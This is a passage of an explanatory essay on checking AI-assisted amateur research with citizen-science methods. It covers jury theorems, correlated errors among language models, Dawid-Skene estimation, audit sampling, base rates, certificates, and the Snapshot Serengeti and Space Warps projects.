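# Quality control for AI-assisted amateur research, with lessons from citizen science

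## Citizen science, AI-assisted amateurs and three ways of checking them

Citizen science is research in which members of the public collect data, classify it or run computations, usually within a project that scientists have designed. An early example is the US National Audubon Society's Christmas Bird Count, which *Assessing data quality in citizen science* (Kosmala, Wiggins and colleagues, 2016) dates to 1900 and credits with more than 200 publications. Professional scientists have long doubted that unpaid, untrained people can produce data good enough to build on. Projects have responded mainly by repeating tasks, inserting items with known answers and having experts audit the records.

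AI-assisted amateur research is much newer than citizen science. The term covers any claimed result that someone without training in the relevant field has produced with substantial help from AI. Such research raises the old doubt about untrained contributors again, now about proofs, experiments and whole papers. Whether the checks used in citizen science also work here depends a good deal on what the contributor submits.

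### What volunteers hand over

*Seven Primary Data Types in Citizen Science Determine Data Quality Requirements* (Stevenson, Suomela and colleagues, 2021) sorts volunteers' contributions into seven types, from carrying an instrument to reporting an observation. It concludes that quality problems depend on the type of contribution and that blanket criticism of volunteer data no longer makes sense.

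A birdwatcher who reports to the online database eBird records seeing a species at a particular place and time, and nobody can go back to check. Stevenson and colleagues note that there is no direct way to judge such a report, so a project has to rely on what it knows about the person's earlier records.

A Galaxy Zoo volunteer submits a label classifying the galaxy in a telescope image. The image stays on the server, where anyone can look at it again. Fortson, Crowston and colleagues (2024) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Science* that volunteers worked through about a million images in the original project.

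Participants in the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search contribute computations, using their own computers to search for very large primes that are one less than a power of two. Stevenson and colleagues group this project with the protein-folding game Foldit and see no data-quality problem in either, because others can openly test each contribution.

Amateur proofs are rarer. Wouter van Doorn works for a customer-service company and almost completed a master's degree in mathematics a decade ago. In November 2025 he posted an argument, worked out without AI, about one of the many problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. He posted it on a website that the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs for these problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known mathematician alive, replied the same day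 that he had found a flaw, but accepted the argument after the two discussed it. Checking a proof by hand essentially requires a competent person who is willing to follow the whole argument.

### Amateurs with AI

*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) describes a way of working in which a person gives direction in plain language while AI agents search the literature, write the code, analyse the data and draft the paper. The name comes from "vibe coding", the habit of letting a model write software without reading what it wrote. In vibe researching, the human remains responsible for quality control and accountable for the work. In fully automated research, at the far end of Feng and Liu's scale, quality control falls to "AI (or none)" and accountability is unclear. Feng and Liu assume that the person directing the agents is a researcher with intuition for the domain and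 a critical eye. An amateur who works this way has the same responsibilities but lacks the training they call for.

Mathematics has the best-documented cases. Until the spring of 2026, most of the new AI results on Bloom's site came from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models. This surprised Bloom because several companies were trying the same problems with stronger internal models. The contributors included Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who used ChatGPT to produce a proof of a 60-year-old conjecture that specialists then took up. Price was 23 and had no advanced mathematical training, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*.

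Their tools are ordinary. Price asks a chatbot for a solution, pastes the answer into a fresh session to have it checked, and repeats this until the result looks workable. He says he does not know enough mathematics to verify the result. Castelvecchi (2026) warns in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that language models used this way miss many errors and report some that do not exist. Barreto has also used Aristotle, a tool from the startup Harmonic, to certify a proof's logic.

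In machine learning, the equivalent is a loop that runs experiments. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released one called autoresearch, in which a single agent keeps improving a piece of code (Fortune, 2026) by trying changes that might raise a metric the user has chosen. Feng and Liu also list The AI Scientist, a system that goes from idea to finished paper for under $15.

Nobody has a good count of the amateurs doing research with AI. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) estimated that roughly 1.3 million people a week use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, but that includes researchers, students and engineers. Contaldi (2026) counted papers on arXiv, the server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post work before peer review. Mathematics papers, excluding those also listed under computer science, rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a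 year later. About two-thirds of the growth came from an increase in distinct authors, and single-author papers rose from 1,142 to 3,049. An influx of amateurs could explain this pattern, but so could professionals finishing alone what they used to do with students, and the records don't include career stage or use of AI. Moderators do encounter amateurs. Philip Cohen, introducing an AI policy for the social-science server SocArXiv, wrote of many independent researchers who want to meet scholarly standards but need guidance.

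### The three checks

Redundancy means giving the same task to several contributors and combining or comparing their answers. Snapshot Serengeti, a project that identifies African animals in photographs from automatic cameras, shows each image to between 5 and 25 volunteers and takes the most common answer. Stevenson and colleagues explain that when people disagree, software can ask more people, mark the image as unclassifiable or pass it to an expert. The method relies on people making different mistakes. If a blurred photograph misleads everyone in the same way, the errors are correlated, and a large majority can be wrong. Checkers who all consult the same AI model may have this problem too.

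A gold-standard item is a task whose answer the organisers already know, mixed in with the ordinary ones. Stardust@home, whose volunteers look for traces of interstellar dust, includes known cases among its images and shows people their success rate. Planet Hunters, a search for planets around other stars, plants artificial signals for the same purpose. Planted items test the contributor, so a good score on them is a reason to trust that person's other answers, provided the planted items resemble the rest and contributors can't tell which ones they are.

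In an expert audit, a specialist checks all contributions, a random sample, or only those that have been flagged. It helps if the volunteer has kept a photograph or specimen for the expert to examine. Checking everything soon becomes impractical, so Project FeederWatch, a survey of birds at garden feeders, uses a filter that flags unlikely species and unusually high counts for regional experts to review. Kosmala and colleagues report that only 1.3% of observations over three years needed this review. Such a filter cannot catch wrong records that look plausible.

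### A label and a claim

In a citizen science project, scientists set the question, choose the images, write the list of permitted answers and plan the analysis before volunteers begin. Each volunteer's label is one of millions of similar small answers. An amateur's paper makes a single long claim, and it can be wrong in its question, method or evidence, all of which the amateur and the AI chose together. Citizen science projects also use AI heavily, for instance to decide which galaxy images still need a person to look at them, so the use of AI does not by itself explain the difference.

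Amateurs can even leave the choice of question to the AI. In *You Should Do a Breakthrough*, Zucker relays the account of Matty Hempstead, an Australian computer science graduate. Hempstead gave ChatGPT 5.6 Pro a link to a list of conjectures in graph theory, told it to pick an open one and find a counterexample, and took a nap. By his account, the model refuted a conjecture that had stood for about 22 years and that he had never heard of.

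Errors also add up differently in a proof than in a set of labels. A set of galaxy images with 1% of its labels wrong is still accurate enough for many purposes. But if a proof has 40 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 40 hold is 0.99 to the power of 40, or about 67%, so about one such proof in three fails.

Each of the three checks relies on labels being alike. Votes can be counted because everyone answers the same question from the same list, whereas two correct proofs of a theorem may have no steps in common. Planting items with known answers works because a known galaxy looks like an unknown one, but a solved theorem is a poor substitute for an open one, if only because the model may have read the solution. An audit of a random sample shows what share of papers are flawed, but not whether a particular paper can be trusted.

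AI-assisted papers can also take longer to check than photographs, many of which an expert can judge at a glance. Bloom describes papers of 100 to 200 pages in which AI generated the proof, checked it and wrote it up, and which "no human has read".

Some claims avoid most of this because they include the evidence needed to check them. A counterexample like the one Hempstead asked for is a single graph, and others can usually check it by computing a few of its properties. Computer scientists use the term "certificate" for extra output that lets others confirm a result with far less work than it took to produce. Much AI-assisted work comes without a certificate, including nearly all of it outside mathematics and computing.

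### Six flaws, and who makes them

An AI-assisted result can go wrong in at least six ways that a check would need to catch.

1. A step in the proof is wrong, or the code has a bug. Northwest Quantum Nexus' *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research* puts AI-generated proofs at correct perhaps three-quarters of the time, a rate that surely varies with the model and the problem.
2. The data or the citations are invented. CERN Courier (2026) mentions submissions to arXiv with references to papers that do not exist, and with a leftover note from the model to fill in the real numbers.
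3. The answer is correct but belongs to a different question. OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October 2026, and 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step; four days later, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.
4. The result is already known. On Christmas morning 2025 Barreto announced an AI solution to Erdős problem 333, and within hours another user pointed to a paper of 1977 in which Erdős had settled it.
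5. The measured gain is noise, or comes from test-set leakage, which means that examples meant for scoring a model have found their way into its training. VentureBeat describes 35 agents running 333 unsupervised experiments in one night; if no change had any real effect and each had a 1-in-20 chance of looking like an improvement, about 17 would still look like one.
6. The evidence does not support the conclusion. A researcher who went through some 200 AI-generated economics papers from a University of Zurich team told Guangming Daily's *AI当“科研搭子”，你真的放心吗？* (2026) that key robustness checks were often missing or there only for form's sake.

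One way to check for the fourth flaw is to ask a chatbot whether a result is already known. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, tested this with 40 questions from newly accepted papers. GPT-6-Astra correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers; the rest made open questions sound partly answered. When models were given the papers that answered a question, they recognised it as studied in 88% to 100% of cases. Barreto had the opposite problem, an old result that passed for new. Models seem dependable at catching this once they have the right paper, but a person or a search tool still has to find it.

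Professionals make these errors too. In figures collected by Kosmala and colleagues, experts identifying animals in the Serengeti photographs were right 96.6% of the time, and most of their errors came from fatigue and data-entry slips. Professionals recording target plant species were right 88% of the time. Experienced observers counting moose from the air in Alaska, alone and in ideal conditions, saw 68% of the animals known to be there.

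AI-assisted work by trained people has the same kinds of flaws as amateurs' work. OpenAI withdrew 3 proofs and repaired 14 others within four days of its October release, which Leech and colleagues call normal for mathematics at the frontier. An earlier mathematical claim by the company was called a "dramatic misrepresentation", according to Smithsonian Magazine. *Can LLMs Produce Original Astronomy Research in a Semester?* (2026) describes a graduate astronomy class that spent a semester on research projects with language models. Every student finished a draft, but no draft was ready to submit, and the students had encountered unreliable citations and faulty code. Kosmala and colleagues propose calling volunteer data good when its accuracy and bias are comparable to those of professionals' data. That comparison is harder to make for AI-assisted papers, because few people have measured how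 often professionals' papers contain each of the six flaws.

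## What theory says repetition, test items and audits can catch

Citizen science projects repeat tasks because they expect a majority to be more reliable than its individual members. In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when this is true. His jury theorem covers majority votes on questions with one right and one wrong answer. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and that voters' errors are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Under these conditions, the chance that the majority is right rises with each pair of voters added to an odd-sized group and approaches certainty.

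The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares such voters to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. In a large group, the share of correct votes settles close to each voter's chance of being right. If that chance is 51%, a big enough group will almost always have a correct majority, but if it is 49%, adding voters makes a correct majority less likely.

Suppose five people independently check a proof and each gives the right verdict 80% of the time. The chance that all five are right is 0.8^5, or 32.8%. The chance that exactly four are right is 5 × 0.8^4 × 0.2, or 41.0%, and the chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.8^3 × 0.2^2, or 20.5%. These add up to a 94% chance that the majority is right. With nine such checkers, the chance would be 98%.

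If all five instead share one judgement in 30% of cases, perhaps because they pasted the proof into the same chatbot and accepted its answer, their five votes count as one in those cases. Accuracy then falls to 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.942, or 90%. More checkers help only in the other 70% of cases, so no number of them can raise accuracy above 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7, or 94%, which is about what five independent checkers achieve.

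Unanimous verdicts lose even more of their value. About one in nine is wrong with the shared judgement, compared with about one in a thousand when errors are independent.

Checkers who never meet can still make the same errors. The encyclopedia's article lists common causes such as shared evidence, shared methods and distracting conditions. Errors may be independent once these causes are fixed, but applying the theorem separately to each kind of case still fails for the kinds that mislead nearly everyone. In those cases each voter is right less than half the time, and a larger group does worse.

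### How often language models make the same mistake

An amateur who asks several chatbots to check a proof is counting on them to make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Switching to stronger models therefore does not make their errors independent.

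*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes didn't show which one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of nine AI models was worth. The models, from seven families, judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 human annotators was treated as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means identical errors. Under a formula from survey statistics, k voters with average correlation r are equivalent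 to k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent voters, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. The panel was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. The panel was wrong in 9.1% of its unanimous verdicts.

Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. By a rougher estimate, ten human annotators were equivalent to between four and six on this and two similar tasks. The gap between models and people is wider in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people.

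Pairwise correlations may not show how often every model fails on the same question. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, counted these shared failures in tests of up to 67 models. Every model failed on 5.2% of the mathematics problems (17 questions), 7.9% of the hard programming problems (5 questions) and 12.7% of the science questions that required a free answer (10 questions). The percentages are rough because the counts are so small. Like the shared judgement in the five-checker example, these failures limit voting, because a vote cannot select a right answer that no model gave. When Chen offered the same science questions as multiple choice, the universal failures disappeared, presumably in part because some models guessed correctly. Research claims are more like the free-answer questions.

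Asking the same model again provides weaker evidence than asking a different one. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which models answered each question 50 times. On graduate-level science questions where at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model by now, but checking a proof in a fresh session of the same chatbot has the same weakness.

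Pressing the model to reconsider may not help either. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), all eight candidate answers to a medical question often agreed, and these unanimous answers were wrong 13% to 22% of the time on three standard question sets and 79% of the time on the hardest set. Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Retrieved counter-evidence caught some errors that repetition had missed, overturning 14% to 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers, but it also overturned 3% to 5.5% of the right ones.

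Using models from different companies can make their errors less correlated without much reducing how often they accept the same false claims. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested this by having pairs of models judge the same true and false claims. In one version, mixing families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, that share rose slightly. It also depends on how often each model is wrong on its own, so adding a different but weaker checker may not reduce it.

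Pooling works much better for finding faults. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 of them, and all the systems together found 93. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) also reports a gain, from 71.6% for the best model to 83.3% for several combined. Pooling keeps an error that only one reviewer notices, whereas a vote would discard it. Pooling also adds false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. His best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and someone has to decide which are right.

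Voting does help when models are equally good and fail on different questions. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) treats this difference in errors as the decisive condition for using consensus as a check, and Chen found that mixing models of matched quality gained an average of 2.7 percentage points over resampling the best one. For an amateur, asking several chatbots is a good way to find objections to a proof but a much less reliable way to confirm that it is correct.

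### Estimating error rates without known answers

A plain majority vote gives a careless contributor the same weight as a careful one. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a solution for medical records, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and nobody knows the true answers. Their method estimates the true answers and the doctors' error rates together. It describes each contributor by a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each answer for each true answer. It assumes that contributors err independently of one another, given the true answer.

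1. Guess the true answer to every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and count how often each contributor gave each answer for each supposed truth. This fills in the confusion matrices and shows how common each answer is overall.
3. For each item, take each possible answer in turn. Multiply its overall frequency by the probability, from each contributor's matrix, of the response that person gave. Rescale the results so that they add up to one.
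4. Repeat the counting and the multiplication, with the new probabilities in place of the guesses, until the figures stop changing.

Accounting for each contributor's error rates can overturn a majority vote. Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* gives an example in which the true answer is A for 20% of items and B for 80%. Two contributors label an item A and one labels it B. The two who chose A are error-prone. They label a true B as A 40% and 30% of the time, and a true A correctly 75% and 65% of the time. The third contributor labels 80% of true Bs as B, but only 10% of true As. Multiplying each answer's share of items by the probabilities of the three labels gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 for A and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768 for B. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives B a probability of 89%.

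This can work well with separate human contributors. In EACL's *Aggregating MA*, a teaching example for language researchers, the method got about 93% of the labels right, three percentage points more than majority voting.

Estimating contributors' skill from their agreement with each other can fail when they share errors. Suppose five checkers answer yes-or-no questions. Three pass on the verdicts of one AI model, which is right 80% of the time, and the other two work independently and are each right 90% of the time. The three copies always form the majority, so the method's initial guesses are the model's verdicts. Measured against those guesses, the copies score 100% and the independent checkers only 74%. The next round therefore gives the copies total weight, and later rounds change nothing. The final answers are right 80% of the time. If the organisers had known to count the three copies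 as one vote, a simple majority would have been right 95% of the time.

Kohli's panel of nine models had a milder form of the problem. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% on the sentence pairs, slightly below the majority vote's 72.0%, but it beat the majority vote by 0.8 points on another task.

Statisticians have tried to model the dependence between errors. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) allows for groups of classifiers that err together, which helps if the groups are easy to identify. In *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025), a standard search for dependencies linked every classifier to every other and had trouble converging on a solution. The underlying difficulty is that a model that includes dependence has more unknowns than the data can determine, as Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) found with veterinary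 tests in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*. In the simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, ignoring the dependence gave biased estimates, but better ones than treating a single imperfect test as infallible.

### What known answers add

With gold-standard items, organisers can count each checker's errors instead of guessing at them, as Space Warps does for volunteers who search for gravitational lenses. Organisers can also count how often two checkers fail on the same item.

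Measuring a checker's accuracy takes many test items. A checker who gets 80 of 100 right could have a true success rate anywhere from about 72% to 88%. Measuring how often two checkers make the same mistake takes even more. If each accepts 10% of false claims, both should accept about one of 100 false test claims when their errors are independent, and four or five when their errors correlate at 0.39. A single small test could easily give the same result in both cases.

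An answer key also makes marking easier. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), AI judges' verdicts correlated at 0.90 or higher when they decided whether a review had spotted a planted error, but at 0.32 to 0.58 when they decided whether a complaint about an unaltered paper was justified.

Gorbett and colleagues found a partial substitute for known answers. They asked models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, and a checker can see this without knowing the answer. If two models accept both claims, they share an error. The test misses a model that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, as a model that confidently misunderstands a theorem probably would.

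### What a clean sample means

Suppose an expert audits n records chosen at random from a large batch in which a share e is wrong. All n are right with probability (1 − e)^n, so the chance that the sample contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − e)^n. With 5% of records wrong and a sample of 20, this is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, so more than a third of such audits would find no errors. At that error rate, the expert would have to check 59 records for a 95% chance of finding an error.

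The same formula gives an upper limit on the error rate after a clean audit. If n audited records contain no errors, the highest plausible error rate is the e at which a sample of that size would be error-free only 5% of the time, so (1 − e)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − e) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − e) is close to −e when e is small, e is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean records, an auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the batch are wrong.

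This assumes that the expert recognises every error. If the expert notices only half of them, the chance of finding at least one in the sample of 20 falls from 64% to 40%, and the upper limit on the error rate given by the rule of three doubles, from three divided by the sample size to six divided by the sample size.

The limit also applies to the batch as a whole, not to each record. Suppose 10 of 1,000 AI-assisted results are flawed and 12 make startling claims. Eight of the flawed results are among those 12, which is plausible because a mistake is an easy way to reach a startling conclusion. The batch has an error rate of 1%, but two-thirds of its startling results are wrong. A random sample of 100 would include, on average, about one of the 12. Wildlife records have the same problem with rare species, which is one reason to flag unlikely sightings as well as sample at random. A low error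 rate in an audit of an author's routine work is therefore weak evidence that the author is right about a single claim that an old conjecture is false.

### When most submissions are wrong

A reviewer with low error rates can still pass mostly wrong results if few of the results submitted are right. Suppose a forum receives 1,000 claimed results, of which 20 (2%) are right, and a reviewer passes 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The reviewer then passes 19 right results and 98 wrong ones, so only 16% of the results that pass are right.

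A second reviewer with the same error rates, whose errors are independent of the first's, checks those 117 and passes 18 of the right ones and about 10 of the wrong ones, so 65% of what passes is now right. If the second reviewer makes exactly the same errors as the first, all 117 pass again and the share stays at 16%.

Real pairs of reviewers fall somewhere between making independent errors and making identical ones. If each reviewer accepts a share p of false claims and their errors have correlation ρ, Gorbett and colleagues give the chance that both accept a false claim as p² + ρ × p(1 − p). With p at 10% and ρ at 0.39, the average among Kohli's models, that chance is 4.5%, compared with 1% if the errors were independent. The table uses the same correlation for correct submissions.

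| Reviewers | Right results passed (of 20) | Wrong results passed (of 980) | Share of passed results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 19 | 98 | 16% |
| Two, identical errors | 19 | 98 | 16% |
| Two, error correlation 0.39 | 18 | 44 | 29% |
| Two, independent errors | 18 | 10 | 65% |

Before any review, the odds that a submission is right are 1 to 49. A right result is 9.5 times as likely to pass as a wrong one (95% divided by 10%), so each independent pass multiplies the odds by 9.5. If three-quarters of submissions were right before review, one pass from the same reviewer would leave 97% of the accepted results right. A forum that draws its contributors from a mathematics department and one open to everyone could therefore use identical reviewers and still differ greatly in the share of their accepted results that are right.

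The reviewer in this example is also better than some real ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites an AI verifier with a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2% on a standard set of mathematics problems. If the example's reviewer had those rates, only about 5% of the results it passed would be right.

### The cost of a check

The forum needs 1,000 first reviews and 117 second ones to raise the share of right results from 2% to 65%, or about 62 reviews for each right result it accepts. At two hours per review, each right result takes about 124 hours of reviewing, and ten wrong results still get through.

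In citizen science, a second opinion on a galaxy image takes a few seconds of a volunteer's time, about as much as the first. AI has made research papers much quicker to write, but expert review still takes as long as before. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers. Judging these criticisms alone took 469 hours, or nearly six hours a paper.

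AI reviewers are cheap (Litvak paid about 30 cents a paper for the best one), but they are also the most likely to share errors with the AI that wrote the paper. Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers raised overlapping criticisms 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers.

A certificate reduces both the work of checking a result and the chance of error. For example, showing that 8,051 is not prime by hand takes some searching for a factor, but anyone given the factors 83 and 97 can confirm it in a minute by multiplying them. Prime searches attach certificates to computations far too long to repeat casually, and a formal proof does a similar job for a theorem.

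A fluent argument can sway a reviewer's opinion. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) cites a test in which the strongest language model produced "proofs" of false theorems about 29% of the time, and it argues that a check must be something the author cannot pass just by winning agreement. In a proof assistant, that check is the kernel, a small program that accepts a step only if it follows from the rules. Asking a second model whether the proof looks right is not a check of this kind.

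*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes certificates from audits. An audit-like method limits the average error rate over new cases that resemble those already tested, whereas a sound proof procedure limits the chance of accepting any given false claim, however unusual the claim and whatever strategy its author uses. If that chance is one in a million, we would expect about 0.001 false acceptances among the 980 wrong submissions. The low base rate and the author's record then hardly matter.

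Requiring a certificate also moves work to the submitter. A forum can have a computer check each certificate and decline to read any submission that fails, so a thousand bad submissions take some computing time but no expert time. A person still has to confirm that the certified statement is the one the author claims to have proved. Many claims can't come with a certificate, because no short calculation can confirm that a drug works or that a new training method will beat the old one on fresh data.

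## Experiments that marked volunteers against known answers

If volunteers' errors were independent, a handful of votes would be enough to identify almost any animal in a photograph. Snapshot Serengeti's images can be used to test this, because experts separately identified the animals in several thousand of them.

The photographs come from 225 automatic cameras in Serengeti National Park in Tanzania. More than 28,000 volunteers classified 1.51 million images, according to *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2016). Volunteers choose from 48 species and groups or click "nothing here", and beginners can narrow the list by features such as horn shape. The site has no "I don't know" button, because people overused it in an early trial.

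The site stops showing an image once one of these conditions holds:

- The first five people all click "nothing here".
- Ten people in total click "nothing here".
- Ten people in total choose the same species.
- Twenty-five people have named a species, but no ten of them agree.

Volunteers went through photographs faster than the cameras took them, so the site kept showing old ones, and a photograph with an animal in it received about 27 views. The species with the most votes became the answer, even if it had less than half of them.

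Experts then examined 3,829 randomly chosen images and could not identify the animal in 29. The volunteers' vote matched the experts on 3,750 of the rest, or 98% of the whole sample. A single volunteer was right about 85% of the time and a single expert 96.6%, so the vote was slightly more accurate than one expert.

This comparison favours the volunteers in one way. Two of the paper's authors looked at the image and made the final identification when an expert disagreed with the vote, but usually nobody rechecked the image when they agreed, so a wrong vote could count as right if the expert had made the same mistake.

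The vote was right on 90% of photographs with five volunteers, 95% with ten and about 98% with more than twenty. If errors were independent, as Condorcet's jury theorem assumes, five people who are each right 85% of the time would produce a correct majority 97% of the time, and nine would more than 99% of the time. The real votes were less accurate because the volunteers' errors were not independent. Most photographs are easy for everyone, and the mistakes are concentrated on the same few difficult ones.

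### Rare animals

The average is as high as 98% largely because of common and distinctive animals. The vote was right for every giraffe and hippopotamus, but for only 70% of jackals and 50% of aardwolves, small insect-eating relatives of the hyena.

Those last two figures are rough, because the 3,829 images come from a slightly larger set in which experts found only three jackals and two aardwolves. That set comes from Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues (2015), *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species*. The 2016 paper added more images that volunteers had labelled as rare species. The general pattern is clearer. Apart from a few unmistakable animals, the rarer a species was in the photographs, the more often the vote missed it or reported it wrongly.

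Accuracy on civets, genets and striped hyenas stayed low even with votes from 30 volunteers. Swanson and colleagues point out that people get little practice with rare animals and are especially eager to report them.

Base rates make this worse. The project's final labels include 5,303 image sets of spotted hyenas and 115 of striped hyenas. If volunteers had mistaken 1% of the spotted hyenas for striped ones, those 53 errors would account for nearly half of the striped hyena labels but would hardly affect the count of spotted hyenas.

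### Using disagreement to choose images for experts

Experts can't look at every photograph, so researchers need to know which answers are doubtful. Swanson and colleagues tested three measures of doubt, all based on the volunteers' votes.

- **Fraction support** is the share of volunteers who chose the winning species.
- **Fraction blank** is the share who clicked "nothing here" on an image that the vote says contains an animal.
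- **Evenness** measures how widely the votes are spread over different species. It is 0 when everyone names the same species and 1 when every species named has the same number of votes.

The formula for evenness is −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …) / ln S, where S is the number of species named and each p is one species' share of the votes, excluding "nothing here" votes.

One photograph in the 2015 paper received ten votes for spotted hyena, two for warthog, one for jackal and one for wildcat, which are shares of 0.71, 0.14, 0.07 and 0.07. Evenness is the sum of −p ln p over the four shares, divided by ln 4, which gives (0.24 + 0.28 + 0.19 + 0.19) / 1.39 = 0.65. Fraction support, the share of votes for the leading species, is 10 out of 14, or 71%.

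Volunteers disagreed much more about a second photograph. Impala, Grant's gazelle and dik-dik (a very small antelope) had five votes each, three other species shared seven votes, and three people clicked "nothing here". Its evenness is 0.95. The project's answer, impala, was right, but the votes alone gave no reason to prefer it to Grant's gazelle or dik-dik.

Evenness was the best single predictor of whether an answer was right. Answers were correct 99.8% of the time when evenness was below 0.5, 85% when it was above 0.5, and 71% when it was above 0.75. Fraction blank better predicted which photographs even experts could not identify, apparently because some people click "nothing here" when they see a blurred animal and don't want to guess.

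A high score is a reason to check an answer again, but it doesn't mean the answer is wrong. A threshold of 0.5 would send the hyena photograph to an expert, although ten of its 14 voters were right. Most answers are correct even when the score is above 0.75.

For a study of a rare species, Swanson and colleagues recommend that an expert check every image with evenness above 0.5 that the vote assigns to either that species or a similar-looking one. Checking the first group removes false reports, and checking the second recovers animals that volunteers missed. The second check catches plausible-looking errors, which filters like Project FeederWatch's miss.

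The method depends on people disagreeing when they are wrong, and in the Serengeti they nearly always did. Only 0.1% of answers with evenness below 0.25 were wrong. Kohli's panel of nine AI models was wrong in 9.1% of its unanimous verdicts. The two figures aren't a fair comparison of people and models, because the tasks are very different and most of the Serengeti images are easy. But a project that uses disagreement between AI checkers to decide what an expert reads should first measure how often those checkers agree on a wrong answer.

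### Planting lenses in the sky

Swanson and colleagues' 2015 paper reports that a simple count of volunteers' votes in the Serengeti project was about 97% accurate, and that giving more weight to more accurate volunteers raised this only to about 98%. Weighting helps more when people are looking for something very rare.

Volunteers on the project Space Warps look for gravitational lenses. A lens forms when a massive galaxy bends the light of a galaxy behind it, making the distant galaxy appear as an arc, a ring or several copies. Spiral arms and colliding galaxies can look much like lenses. *Space Warps* (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, 2015) describes the project's first search, which divided a survey of 160 square degrees of sky into about 430,000 overlapping tiles. About 37,000 volunteers made 11 million classifications in eight months.

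The organisers mixed two kinds of gold-standard image into the stream. Some were real survey images with a simulated lens added, and others were real images in which experts had found no lens. Both kinds had to look like the rest of the survey, or volunteers could have learned to recognise the tests without learning what a lens looks like.

Planted images made up 40% of the first 20 that a volunteer saw. The share then fell in steps to 10% and stayed there to keep volunteers alert. Immediately after each planted image, a message told the volunteer whether they had been right. A volunteer's first 60 images included about nine simulated lenses and nine fields known to be empty. Real lenses are far rarer than that, so the site also displayed how often simulated ones were appearing, to keep people from expecting a lens everywhere.

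### From votes to a probability

The planted images give each volunteer a confusion matrix with two independent entries: the share of simulated lenses they marked as lenses and the share of empty fields they left unmarked.

Call the first figure a and the second b, and let P be the current probability that an image contains a lens. When the volunteer votes "lens", the software applies Bayes' theorem:

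new P = P × a / (P × a + (1 − P) × (1 − b))

For a "no lens" vote, 1 − a replaces a, and b replaces 1 − b. The new P is the starting point for the next volunteer's vote.

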